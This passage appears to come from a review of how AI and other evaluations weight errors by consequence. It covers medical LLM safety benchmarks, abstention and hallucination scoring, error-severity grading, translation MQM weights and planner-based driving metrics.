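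$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met, positive and negative}}{\text{total of the positive points}}$$

A long answer can earn enough positive points to outweigh a dangerous mistake. Suppose 30 positive points are available. An answer that earns 25 of them but loses 9 for recommending a dangerous drug combination scores 53 percent. A short, safe answer that earns 12 points scores 40 percent.

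*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang et al., 2025) limits this kind of compensation for some errors. Its test, CSEDB, has 17 safety criteria and 13 effectiveness criteria. An expert committee weighted each criterion from 1 to 5 by clinical risk. Thirty-two specialists developed and reviewed 2,069 questions across 26 hospital departments. The total score is a weighted average over all questions.

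Eight of the safety criteria are pass-or-fail because they concern drugs that a patient must never be given, such as codeine for a child. An answer that fails one of them scores zero on that question, however good the rest of it is. Device standards have similar forbidden errors, but here a zero only lowers the model's average and doesn't disqualify it.

The other safety criteria allow partial credit, so a more harmful answer can get a higher score. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about drugs for a patient with kidney disease, with three rules worth 5, 4 and 3 points. A model that identifies only the main contraindication gets 5/12, or 0.42. By the same formula, a model that misses the main contraindication but satisfies the other two rules gets 7/12, or 0.58, even though its answer could do far more harm.

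The weights also vary much less than in NOHARM. A question at the highest risk level counts five times as much as one at the lowest, while a severe error in NOHARM counts 24 times as much as a mild one. Five poor answers to routine questions therefore lower a model's CSEDB score as much as one failure to recognize a heart attack.

Wang and colleagues tested six models in mid-2025. The models averaged 54.7 percent on safety and 62.3 percent on effectiveness, and they scored 13.3 percent lower on high-risk questions than on the rest. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because pass-or-fail questions give no credit for partly correct answers and absolute contraindications are likely to carry high weights.

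MedGPT, a medical model from the Chinese company Medlinker, came first by a wide margin. Several of the lead authors work for Medlinker. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 0 and 0.37 on every one of the 30 criteria, far below the other general models. Scores that low suggest a technical problem with its answers more than a lack of medical knowledge.

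Wang and colleagues also checked how bad a model's worst answer was likely to be. They asked each model the same 60 questions ten times and calculated the expected score of the worst answer among $k$ attempts. DeepSeek-R1's expected worst score was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 with up to three attempts and about 0.4 with ten. Averaging the scores of single attempts does not show this variation. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 5 percent of the time, an evaluator who asks once will probably miss it. But if ten patients ask the same question, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one gets the dangerous answer.

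### Whether the weights reorder the models

NOHARM ranks models differently from other tests. Wu and colleagues compared it with six benchmarks of general ability and medical knowledge using $R^2$, the share of the variation in one score that another score predicts. Across all models, the median $R^2$ was 0.62 for the NOHARM score and 0.53 for the severe error rate. Among the top half of models on each benchmark, the medians fell to 0.20 and 0.09. Wu and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks are of little use for judging how safe the best models are.

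More than half of that fall is what arithmetic alone would produce. Models in the top half resemble each other more, which weakens any correlation. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping only the top half reduces their variance to 36 percent of the original. An $R^2$ of 0.62 would then become

$$\frac{0.62 \times 0.36}{(1 - 0.62) + 0.62 \times 0.36} \approx 0.37$$

The same calculation would reduce 0.53 to 0.29. The observed figures are even lower, so the best models may differ in safety in ways that other tests don't detect, but chance could also explain the remaining gap.

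NOHARM gives less information about the best models than its size suggests. It presents each of its 100 cases in eleven versions, the original and ten with physician-approved changes that shouldn't affect the right advice. Models tend to perform similarly on all versions of a case. Given the correlations that Wu and colleagues report, the 1,100 tasks provide roughly as much information as 115 to 185 independent ones. A severe error rate of 8 percent would have a margin of error of 4 or 5 percentage points, so the true order of several leading models could be almost anything.

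The consequence weights seem to explain little of the reordering. When Wu and colleagues dropped the length penalty and the rule that a severe error scores zero, the models stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.99). Ranking them by severe errors alone, ignoring mild and moderate ones, also produced almost the same order (0.96).

Small changes to the weights make little difference to the ranking, but this is less reassuring because Wu and colleagues chose the weights for that reason. They searched a grid of possible weights for a region where the ranking was stable and took the lowest values that met their target. At that target, moving one step on the grid swaps the order of about one pair of models in 40. This stability isn't evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

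None of these comparisons gives all errors equal weight, so they can't fully separate the effect of weighting from the effect of counting omissions. Counting omissions probably has the larger effect. A multiple-choice exam such as MedQA, a common test of medical knowledge, lists the possible answers, so a model can't fail by leaving one out. In an open consultation, the model has to produce every necessary action itself, and most of the severe errors on NOHARM are omissions.

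CSEDB allows a more direct test, because Wang and colleagues publish each model's score on each criterion. In 12 of the 15 possible pairs among the six models, one model scores at least as high as the other on all 30 criteria, so no positive weights could reverse their order. MedGPT scores higher than OpenAI's o3 on 28 criteria, ties with it on one, and scores lower on not discouraging essential vaccinations.

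The other two pairs are closer. DeepSeek-R1 leads o3 on 20 criteria and trails on 9. If each criterion had the same number of questions, o3 would overtake DeepSeek-R1 only if the criteria that favor o3 had almost four times the weight of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B have unweighted averages of 0.504 and 0.496, so ordinary differences in weights could decide which ranks higher. As with glucose forecasters, weights matter mainly when models are similar in quality, and hospitals often have to choose between such models.

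### Triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Sending someone home during a heart attack can kill them, whereas sending someone to hospital with a cold wastes their evening and takes up staff time that another patient may need.

Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to two chatbots, and 50 of them have an emergency.

| Chatbot | Emergencies sent home | Minor cases sent to hospital | Accuracy |
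|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 38 of 950 (4%) | 95.2% |
| Cautious | 2 of 50 (4%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | 90.3% |

The cautious chatbot is less accurate, but it prevents eight missed emergencies while adding 57 needless visits. It is the better choice if a missed emergency is worse than about seven needless visits, and few doctors would dispute that it is.

The answer depends on who uses the chatbot. If only 5 people in 1,000 had an emergency and the error rates stayed the same, the cautious chatbot would cause about 75 needless visits for each emergency it caught. That might be worthwhile for a heart attack, but the extra patients would noticeably increase hospitals' workload. The evaluator should therefore publish both error rates and the share of test cases that were emergencies. Either rate alone is easy to improve, since a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never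 miss an emergency.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5 to 13 percent of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe. A single rate of unsafe answers doesn't show how the answers were wrong, which a hospital planning for extra visits and a patient worried about a missed emergency would both need to know.

Real triage also has more than two outcomes. A chatbot can tell someone to see a doctor the next day. In an emergency, this is a smaller error than telling them to do nothing, but it could still be fatal. The chatbot can also say which new symptoms should send the patient to hospital. Such warnings limit the harm of wrongly telling someone to stay at home, and leaving them out is an error of omission. Wu and colleagues include them among the appropriate actions in their example of a urinary infection.

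Deciding which cases are emergencies can be harder than grading the answers. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which ranks models on diagnostic safety, originally took its reference answers from a dataset that gives every patient with a condition the same severity, so a healthy 25-year-old with pneumonia would be as urgent as a frail 85-year-old. After reviewing the medical literature, Cortico judged that about two thirds of the models' answers it had penalized were safe.

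Cortico now keeps each case as it is, corrects it using a published rule about warning signs, or sets it aside. It set these rules in advance and tested them on new cases. The first trial failed for one group of cases and showed too little agreement between reviewers, so Cortico set that group aside. A second trial met five of six criteria. Labeling mistakes matter more when consequence weights are high, because one case wrongly labeled an emergency can lower a sensible model's score more than several real but minor errors.

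### Rated harm and actual harm

In all these tests, as with the glucose grids, experts estimate the harm instead of observing it. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people judged health answers from language models. The panels generally had five or fewer members, who often used five-point scales or criteria created for the study. The studies' stated limitations included the judges' subjectivity and the lack of standard measures.

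NOHARM is stronger than most of these studies because it used 29 physicians and a written definition of each level of harm. The three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5 percent of the time on actions the physicians considered appropriate or inappropriate. But agreement doesn't prove that the physicians were right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflect how doctors practice at academic medical centers, and they warn against reading the error rates as rates of real injuries.

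As with error grids, the defense for using expert ratings is that direct evidence of harm is too hard to collect. It is even harder to collect for language models, because a model may be out of date before enough injuries occur to compare it with another. Experts can rate a model's advice before anyone is hurt, and once the model is in use, hospitals could check those ratings against recorded incidents, at least for the more common errors.

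Replacing the experts with language models makes the problem worse. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Nasser in which different models scored the same answers with an agreement of 0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each model was consistent with itself, but the models used the scale differently. To address this, *No-Harm-Jury* has a panel of models grade every answer on several kinds of harm, for a total of 35 scores per answer. Averaging reduces the influence of any one model, but it doesn't show which standard for severe harm is right.

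The program that grades NOHARM answers does much better because its task is easier. Physicians have already decided how harmful each action is, so the program only has to identify which actions an answer contains. On CSEDB, DeepSeek-R1 has to judge whether an answer satisfies a criterion, which is harder. On 411 cancer-care criteria, its agreement with physicians was 0.60 on a scale up to 1, and the physicians' agreement with each other was only 0.63. Random guessing would give about 0.5 if both verdicts were equally common.

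### Whether clinicians catch the errors

A doctor who reads a model's advice before acting on it may reject a dangerous recommendation or order a test that the model omitted. Potential harm would then overstate actual harm. According to a survey that Wu and colleagues cite, 72 percent of American doctors use these tools.

But an omission is harder to catch than an error the doctor can see on the screen, such as a wrong dose. Omissions are especially hard to catch in the NOHARM cases, because each began with a primary care doctor who needed a specialist's help. A doctor who didn't know which test to order may not realize that the model left it out.

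In a randomized trial, Wu and colleagues tested how 101 physicians use advice from language models. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two with ordinary references, two with the language model GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. The plans were better when the physicians could use AI, but still far worse than those the best models produced alone. In many conversations, the model's answers included an essential action that the physician then left out of the plan.

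Some of these omissions may be routine steps that busy physicians did not write down, and the list of actions came from language models, which tend to spell everything out. The trial also shows more about whether physicians accept good advice than about whether they stop bad advice. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a doctor overseeing a model will reliably supply what it omits. Physicians who used the model sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case.

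A second language model can also review the advice. Wu and colleagues had models revise their own answers, revise each other's, or combine several answers into one. The best combinations scored higher overall and made fewer severe errors than the best single model, but only when the strongest model wrote the final version. When a weaker model wrote it, an extra review could make the advice worse.

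## Wrong answers, abstentions and rare severe errors in question answering

A model can harm a patient by leaving out a necessary blood test, but it may help a user by declining to answer a factual question if the user would have believed a wrong answer. Most question-answering tests don't reflect this benefit because they give zero points for both a blank and a wrong answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that under this rule guessing always scores better on average than abstaining. If a model has a 5 percent chance of being right, a guess scores 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. They first made the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model, so such tests favor versions that guess. Of ten influential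 benchmarks they examined, nine give virtually no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

Two OpenAI models show how much accuracy can hide. The figures are for SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
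| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But if each wrong answer loses $L$ points, GPT-5-mini scores $16.0 - 20.8L$ and o4-mini scores $20.6 - 76.8L$, so GPT-5-mini is ahead once $L$ exceeds 0.08. GPT-5-mini is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

Better training won't eliminate the problem, because some questions have no answer and some facts appear only once in the training text. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

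### Stating the penalty in the question

Some school exams discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models and also stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$, a model with a probability $p$ of being right should answer when

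$$p - (1-p)L \ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{L}{1+L}$$

This is the same decision threshold as for the glucose alarm, applied to answering a question instead of sounding the alarm. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent.

Stating the scoring rule affects results even when wrong answers carry no penalty. When the prompt for both OpenAI models specified that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8 percent of questions right, compared with 20.2 percent for o4-mini. Its accuracy had been lower in the first test because it abstained more, not because it lacked the knowledge. Gneiting's advice to tell forecasters the scoring rule beforehand therefore applies to language models too.

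Kalai and colleagues also tested whether a stated penalty would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA with and without this safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | With the check |
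|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But with a stated penalty of 1, it raises every model's score. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by never answering, so they were badly overconfident.

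Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty. Following a stated penalty doesn't show that a model can tell a dangerous question from a trivial one. Testing that ability requires giving each question its own penalty and hiding the penalties from the model.

### A cost for each question

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigns such costs to 15,000 questions. Half have a known answer and come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half require a refusal because they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise.

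| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Right answer | $+1$ |
| Wrong answer | $-L$, which differs between questions |
| Refusing a question that requires refusal | $+1$ |
| Refusing a question that has an answer | $-C$, the same for every question |

The penalty for refusing, $C$, represents the trouble of getting the answer elsewhere, for example from customer support. Lei and colleagues set it to 2.

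To estimate $L$, they showed language models 18,750 sets of four questions. In each set, the judges chose the questions where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. Two models judged each set, and others joined if they disagreed. Lei and colleagues then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each question a position $\eta_i$ on a scale of severity, and converted the positions into costs:

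$$L_i = 2\exp(\eta_i - \text{median}\,\eta)$$

The costs range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.12 and a median of 2. Lei and colleagues chose that median because people tend to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain.

The ratios between costs are harder to defend, because best-worst choices measure agreement among judges rather than harm. If judges would call question $i$ worse than question $j$ 90 percent of the time, question $i$ gets nine times the cost of question $j$. A question that judges would place above the median question 98 percent of the time gets a cost of about 100, whether an error on it would be ten times or ten thousand times as harmful as an error on the median question.

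Lei and colleagues also had 25 master's and doctoral students judge 1,500 of the questions. The students' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. When Lei and colleagues shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source, none of 9,999 shuffles gave a correlation that high, so the agreement wasn't only about which fields are risky. The result supports the order of the costs but gives little evidence of their size.

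### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a question has an answer and the model has a probability $p$ of getting it right. Answering earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, and refusing earns $-C$. The model should answer when

$$p - (1-p)L \ge -C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{L - C}{1 + L}$$

A needless refusal also does harm, so the model should accept more risk of a wrong answer to avoid one. For a question with $L = 9$, the threshold for answering is 0.9 if refusing carries no penalty and 0.7 if the penalty is $C = 2$.

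One question, about when evidence is hearsay, has a cost of 4.77. With $C = 2$, a model should answer it if it is at least 48 percent sure. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused to answer, although the question has a standard answer. Another question, about what two cocktails have in common, has a cost of 1.07. Its threshold is below zero, so a model should answer even if it is almost certainly wrong.

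Like the cocktail question, about half of all questions have a threshold of zero or lower, because the median cost equals the default refusal price. If a model knows that one of these questions has an answer, it should always guess. For these questions, UtilityBench therefore restores the guessing incentive that Kalai and colleagues wanted to remove.

A model usually can't be sure that a question has an answer. If the probability that it has none is $r$, refusing earns $r - (1-r)C$ on average. With $p$ as the overall probability that an answer will be right, the rule becomes

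$$p \ge \frac{L - C + r(1 + C)}{1 + L}$$

When $C = 2$, a 10 percent chance that the question has no answer raises the threshold from 0 to 10 percent if $L = 2$ and from 70 to 73 percent if $L = 9$.

### Which models came out ahead

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The prompt included a hint to answer only if the model had enough information and was confident. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, at 75.0 percent, but ranked 14th in utility, with a score of 0.730. Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked first, with 0.823, although it answered only 61.7 percent of the answerable questions correctly. Gemini refused 91.9 percent of the questions that required refusal, compared with 62.4 percent for Sol.

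Much of the reordering could have happened even if every error had been weighted equally, because refusal is the right response to half the questions. The reordering is therefore not strong evidence that consequence weights change which model is best.

Lei and colleagues don't report a run with equal costs, even in their appendices, but their published rates are enough to calculate one. Their utility score isn't a plain average of points. It keeps a varying share of a model's responses, replaces the rest with refusals, and averages the points over all shares from none to all. In the main test, a model's answers enter before its refusals but otherwise in random order. Before rescaling to run from 0 to 1, the score is therefore

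$$B + \left(1 - \frac{a}{2}\right)G$$

where $B$ is the average for refusing everything, $a$ is the share of questions the model answers, and $G$ is the average number of points its answers gain or lose compared with refusing. The table shows how five models rank among the 20 under different scores, with $C = 2$ throughout.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Accuracy on all questions | Every error costs 2 | Every error costs 5.12 | Each question has its own cost |
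|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 14 |

Sol drops from 1st to 19th when accuracy includes the questions that require refusal, before any error is penalized. Giving each question its own penalty for errors then moves Sol up five places, presumably because its wrong answers had lower penalties, on average, than those of the models it overtook.

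The same is true across all 20 models. The final ranking correlates at only 0.18 with the ranking by accuracy on answerable questions, but at 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on all 15,000 questions and at 0.93 or 0.95 with the equal-cost rankings. Nearly all of the reordering therefore comes from giving credit for correct refusals. The separate costs, which took the most work to produce, mostly reorder models in the middle and lower part of the table.

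Sol trails Gemini 3.6 Flash by 0.09 when each field has its own error penalty, by 0.12 when every error has a penalty of 2, and by 0.15 when every error has a penalty of 5.12. The higher penalties in some fields therefore don't explain the gap between the two models. Lei and colleagues attribute Sol's low score partly to its losses in those fields, where it does lose more than Gemini.

### How many questions have no answer

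The proportion of unanswerable questions matters more than the separate penalties. Sol answers 22 percent of answerable questions wrongly and refuses 3 percent, while Gemini 3.6 Flash answers 16 percent wrongly and refuses 23 percent. If every error carries a penalty of 5.12 points, Sol averages −0.45 points on these questions and Gemini −0.63.

Gemini has the higher average once about 9 percent of questions have no answer. If the penalty for every error is only 2, that threshold rises to about 31 percent. Someone choosing a model for a legal help line should therefore find out how often callers leave out a fact that the answer depends on. A ranking based on a test where half the questions have no answer could lead them to choose the wrong model.

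It can also be hard to say which questions have no answer. One question asks for the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands and offers four drugs. Sol chose propranolol, and Gemini refused. Because the question gives no diagnosis, UtilityBench counts Sol's answer as an error, with a penalty of 14.56. But propranolol is a standard treatment for the most common cause of such tremors. A doctor might object to prescribing it without asking about asthma, which the drug can make worse, but still consider it a reasonable guess.

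### Reasoning, prompts and the price of refusing

Lei and colleagues also let four models reason before answering. For all four, accuracy on answerable questions rose by 7 to 18 percentage points, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly refused fell by 9 to 24 points. The utility score rose from 0.699 to 0.732 for GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 0.748 to 0.691 for MiMo V2.5, and barely changed for the other two. Longer reasoning may lead a model to find a plausible answer to an unanswerable question.

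The prompt matters about as much as the choice of model. Removing the hint about when to refuse lowered the scores of the four models tested by 0.07 to 0.13, while the gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Sol is 0.09. Lei and colleagues also tried replacing the hint with an instruction to consider the consequences of a wrong answer. This worked better than the hint for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but for Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna it was barely better than no instruction.

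The main test records only whether a model answered, not how confident it was. When Lei and colleagues asked five models to state their confidence and ranked the responses by it, the utility score rose by 0.03 to 0.07. Stated confidence therefore gave some indication of which answers were risky, even when the models answered anyway.

The ranking is fairly stable when the refusal penalty $C$ is between 0.5 and 4, but it changes noticeably once $C$ reaches 8 and substantially from 16 upward. Higher penalties favor Sol because it rarely refuses a question it could have answered. If every error carries a penalty of 5.12, Sol's average points overtake those of Gemini 3.6 Flash when $C$ reaches about 10. A needless refusal is then about twice as bad as an average wrong answer. That would be a strange assumption for a company whose support staff can take over, but it might suit someone who needs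 first-aid advice and has nobody else to ask.

### Severity of the answer itself

UtilityBench sets the penalty before anyone sees the answer, so every wrong answer to a question gets the same penalty. But misdating a court ruling by one year does less harm than inventing the ruling. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) grades each answer on a scale from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication, in half-point steps.

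Twenty-one open-weight models answered 10,000 questions in eight fields. Many of the questions were designed to provoke fabrication, and the models' error rates ranged from 50 to 66 percent. Two language models graded each answer, and a third was added if their scores differed by more than a point.

Wang summarizes each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. If $N(m)$ is the number of errors with a severity of at least $m$, then

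$$\log_{10} N(m) = a - b\,m$$

The slope $b$ measures how quickly errors become rarer as they become more severe. With a slope of 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A lower slope means a larger share of errors are severe.

In 85 of the 210 pairs of models, the error rates were within 5 percentage points of each other but the 95 percent intervals for the slopes didn't overlap. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6 percent, but their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12. With each extra point of severity, errors became about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral.

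The figure of 85 is uncertain because it relies on human scoring, and grades from language models alone give only 31 pairs. The human study for which Wang reports agreement between raters covered 519 answers from 15 of the models, or about 35 answers each, far too few to estimate a slope precisely.

The automated grades are noisy too. Agreement between single judges was 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the reliability of the average of two was 0.55. Wang had planned to check whether the ranking of slopes would hold on a coarser severity scale, with a target correlation of at least 0.85. The correlation was 0.43 on a seven-point scale and 0.16 on a five-point scale. Another check, which corrected for judges who graded errors too harshly, fell short of the same target by 0.003.

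More seriously, Wang fits each slope only to errors above a cutoff, and the cutoff differs between models. With automated grading, it was 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which includes all of that model's errors, and 2.5 for Ministral-14B, which includes only 4 percent of its errors. Their slopes therefore describe different parts of the scale. When Wang used the same cutoff for every model, the number of pairs of models that clearly differed was 22, 38, 27 or 2, depending on the cutoff.

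The choice of cutoff reverses one of the main findings. With separate cutoffs, larger models tend to have lower slopes (a correlation of −0.56), which suggests that a larger share of their errors are severe. With a common cutoff of 1.5, larger models tend to have higher slopes (a correlation of +0.84). Wang argues that both results are real because they describe different parts of the severity scale, but they don't clearly show whether a larger model is safer.

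### Counting severe errors directly

Simple counts are a better argument for reporting severity than the slopes are. Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B had almost the same error rate, at 55.8 and 56.4 percent, but the automated judges gave a severity of 3 or more to 371 of Gemma's errors and only 41 of Mistral's. The slopes, 1.04 and 1.25 with overlapping intervals, don't reflect this ninefold difference because a slope fitted above the cutoff shows how quickly errors become less frequent as severity rises, regardless of how many there are.

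Weighting errors by severity can also reverse the ranking of the two models. Gemma is slightly better if every error counts equally, but Mistral is better if an error of severity 3 or more counts for more than about 1.2 milder ones. Few people would give severe errors less weight than that.

Wang compared the number of errors with a severity of at least 3 across all pairs with similar error rates, and found a significant difference in 58 pairs. These counts depend on the automated judges, which were more likely to grade long answers too harshly. If one model writes longer answers than another, this bias could explain some of the difference in their severe errors. Having people check the few hundred answers with the highest severity would help show whether this happened, and would take much less work than grading all 10,000.

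Severe errors are rare, and predicting them from common, mild ones can underestimate how often they occur. Wang fitted each model's slope to its errors on easy questions and extrapolated to severe errors on hard ones. The predicted count was within a factor of 1.5 of the true count for only 4 of the 21 models, and it was too low for the other 17. Hard questions made errors of every severity more common, which results on easy questions couldn't show. To estimate how often a model makes severe errors, an evaluator therefore has to test it on questions as hard as those its users will ask.

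## Weighting errors by operational consequence in translation, driving and weather

Both tests of question answering relied on judges to decide how bad a wrong answer would be. Translation researchers mostly use fixed weights agreed on years ago. Some developers of self-driving cars calculate weights from the program that plans the car's path, and meteorologists base them on the costs a forecast's users face.

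### Translation: weights set by convention

The best-known scheme for weighting translation errors is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for comparing translation programs. Professional translators read each segment alongside its translation, highlight up to five errors, and label each one by type and severity. A minor error, such as an awkward phrase, counts as 1 and a major error as 5. A segment too garbled to analyze counts as 25. Minor punctuation errors count as 0.1, but leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" is a major error because it changes the meaning.

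The MQM standard recommended a weight of 10 for major errors. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. Wu and colleagues later chose their weights for medical errors in a similar way, and neither set of weights measures harm.

Freitag and colleagues also dropped the "critical" severity level, because what counts as critical often depends on context. A wrong dose in a patient leaflet and a wrong verb in a football report can therefore both receive a weight of 5. *REBEAL* (2026) still uses the same weights and scores critical errors as major.

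Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to systems from the 2020 evaluation by WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The table shows how five of the ten English-to-German entries ranked. Human-P is a human translation that deliberately paraphrases. The last column gives the MQM ranking recalculated from the published averages, with major errors and garbled segments given a fifth of their usual weight, so that a major error counts the same as a minor one.

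| Entry | Original WMT rating | Professionals, single rating | MQM | MQM, major error = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-P | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

MQM reverses the original order in 16 of the 45 pairs. For Chinese to English, where the original raters were crowd workers, it reverses 18 of 36.

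The rankings changed mainly because professional translators did the rating, and the weights explain very little of the change. A separate group of professionals gave each segment a single rating from 0 to 6, and their rankings for the two language pairs matched MQM except for one swapped pair and one tie. Counting major errors the same as minor ones changes the order of only 6 of the 90 pairs in the rankings, and for 5 of those the rounded averages are too close to determine the order.

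WMT has since moved away from fixed weights. In 2025 it used MQM for only two of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). For the other 14 it used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark minor and major errors and then give the segment a score from 0 to 100. Only that score counts toward the ranking, so each annotator decides how much a major error matters. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), the score correlated at −0.52 with the number of major errors and −0.20 with the number of minor ones.

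For 2026, WMT (2026) planned a contrastive version, in which annotators see several translations of the same document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on English-to-Japanese translations. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average disagreement between annotators from 20 to 17 points.

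The choice between two established conventions for fixed error weights can reverse a close ranking. *In the Blind* (2026) reports error counts from the 2026 annotations for two kinds of human translation. Translations written from scratch had 1.22 errors per segment, of which 0.30 were major. Corrected machine translations had 0.81, of which 0.36 were major. If major errors have a weight of 5 and other errors a weight of 1, the corrected translations have the lower total, at 2.25 against 2.42. If major errors have the older weight of 10, the translations from scratch have the lower total, at 3.92 against 4.05. The two kinds may cover different documents, so these figures don't show which way of translating is better.

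### Driving: weights computed from a planner

A self-driving car's detector lists the objects around the car, and the planner uses the list to choose a path. The usual score for detectors, mean average precision, penalizes missing a parked car in the distance as much as missing a car braking just ahead.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, used a planner to tell such errors apart. They trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car would be over the next few seconds, given a map and the objects nearby. The evaluator runs this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's list, and measures how much the prediction changes:

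$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta}\sum_{x} p_\Delta(x)\,\ln\frac{p_\Delta(x)}{q_\Delta(x)}$$

Here $p_\Delta(x)$ is the probability that the car will be at position $x$ after a time $\Delta$, according to the planner when it is given the true objects, and $q_\Delta(x)$ is the same probability when it is given the detected objects. A perfect detector scores zero.

Suppose the planner predicts the car's position at only one moment, and there are two possible positions, one if the car drives on and one if it stops. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90 percent probability to driving on. If the detector falsely reports another car directly ahead, this probability falls to 10 percent, and the PKL is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\frac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$. If the falsely reported car is behind instead, and the probability falls only to 88 percent, the PKL is about 0.002. The first error counts almost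 900 times as much as the second, although mean average precision would treat them much the same.

PKL measures how much an error changes the plan, not how much harm the change causes. If the planner should stop with 90 percent probability and a missed pedestrian reduces this to 10 percent, the PKL is again 1.76. Running into a pedestrian and braking for nothing therefore get the same score. To distinguish them, an evaluator needs to add a weight for what happens on each path.

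Philion and colleagues asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard score designed for driving, ranked the two sets differently. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking in 79 percent of 730 responses, though some of their comments suggested they had misunderstood the task. Philion and colleagues analyzed only one real detector, so the experiment doesn't show whether PKL would change which detector ranks first.

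The score also reflects the planner's faults. If a planner ignores people standing at the curb, the score does not penalize a detector for missing them. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that results can change with the planner and advises comparing only scores computed with the same one.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) shows that whether a change to a detector improves driving can depend on the planner that uses its output. The researchers fed the output of three detectors to two planners, and each planner drove for 16 seconds at a time in a simulation based on recorded traffic. Even with perfect data on the objects in view, one planner succeeded in 89.7 percent of cases and the other in only 56.8 percent. When the researchers adapted the detectors to the new vehicles, the better planner succeeded more often with all three, but the weaker one did so with only two.

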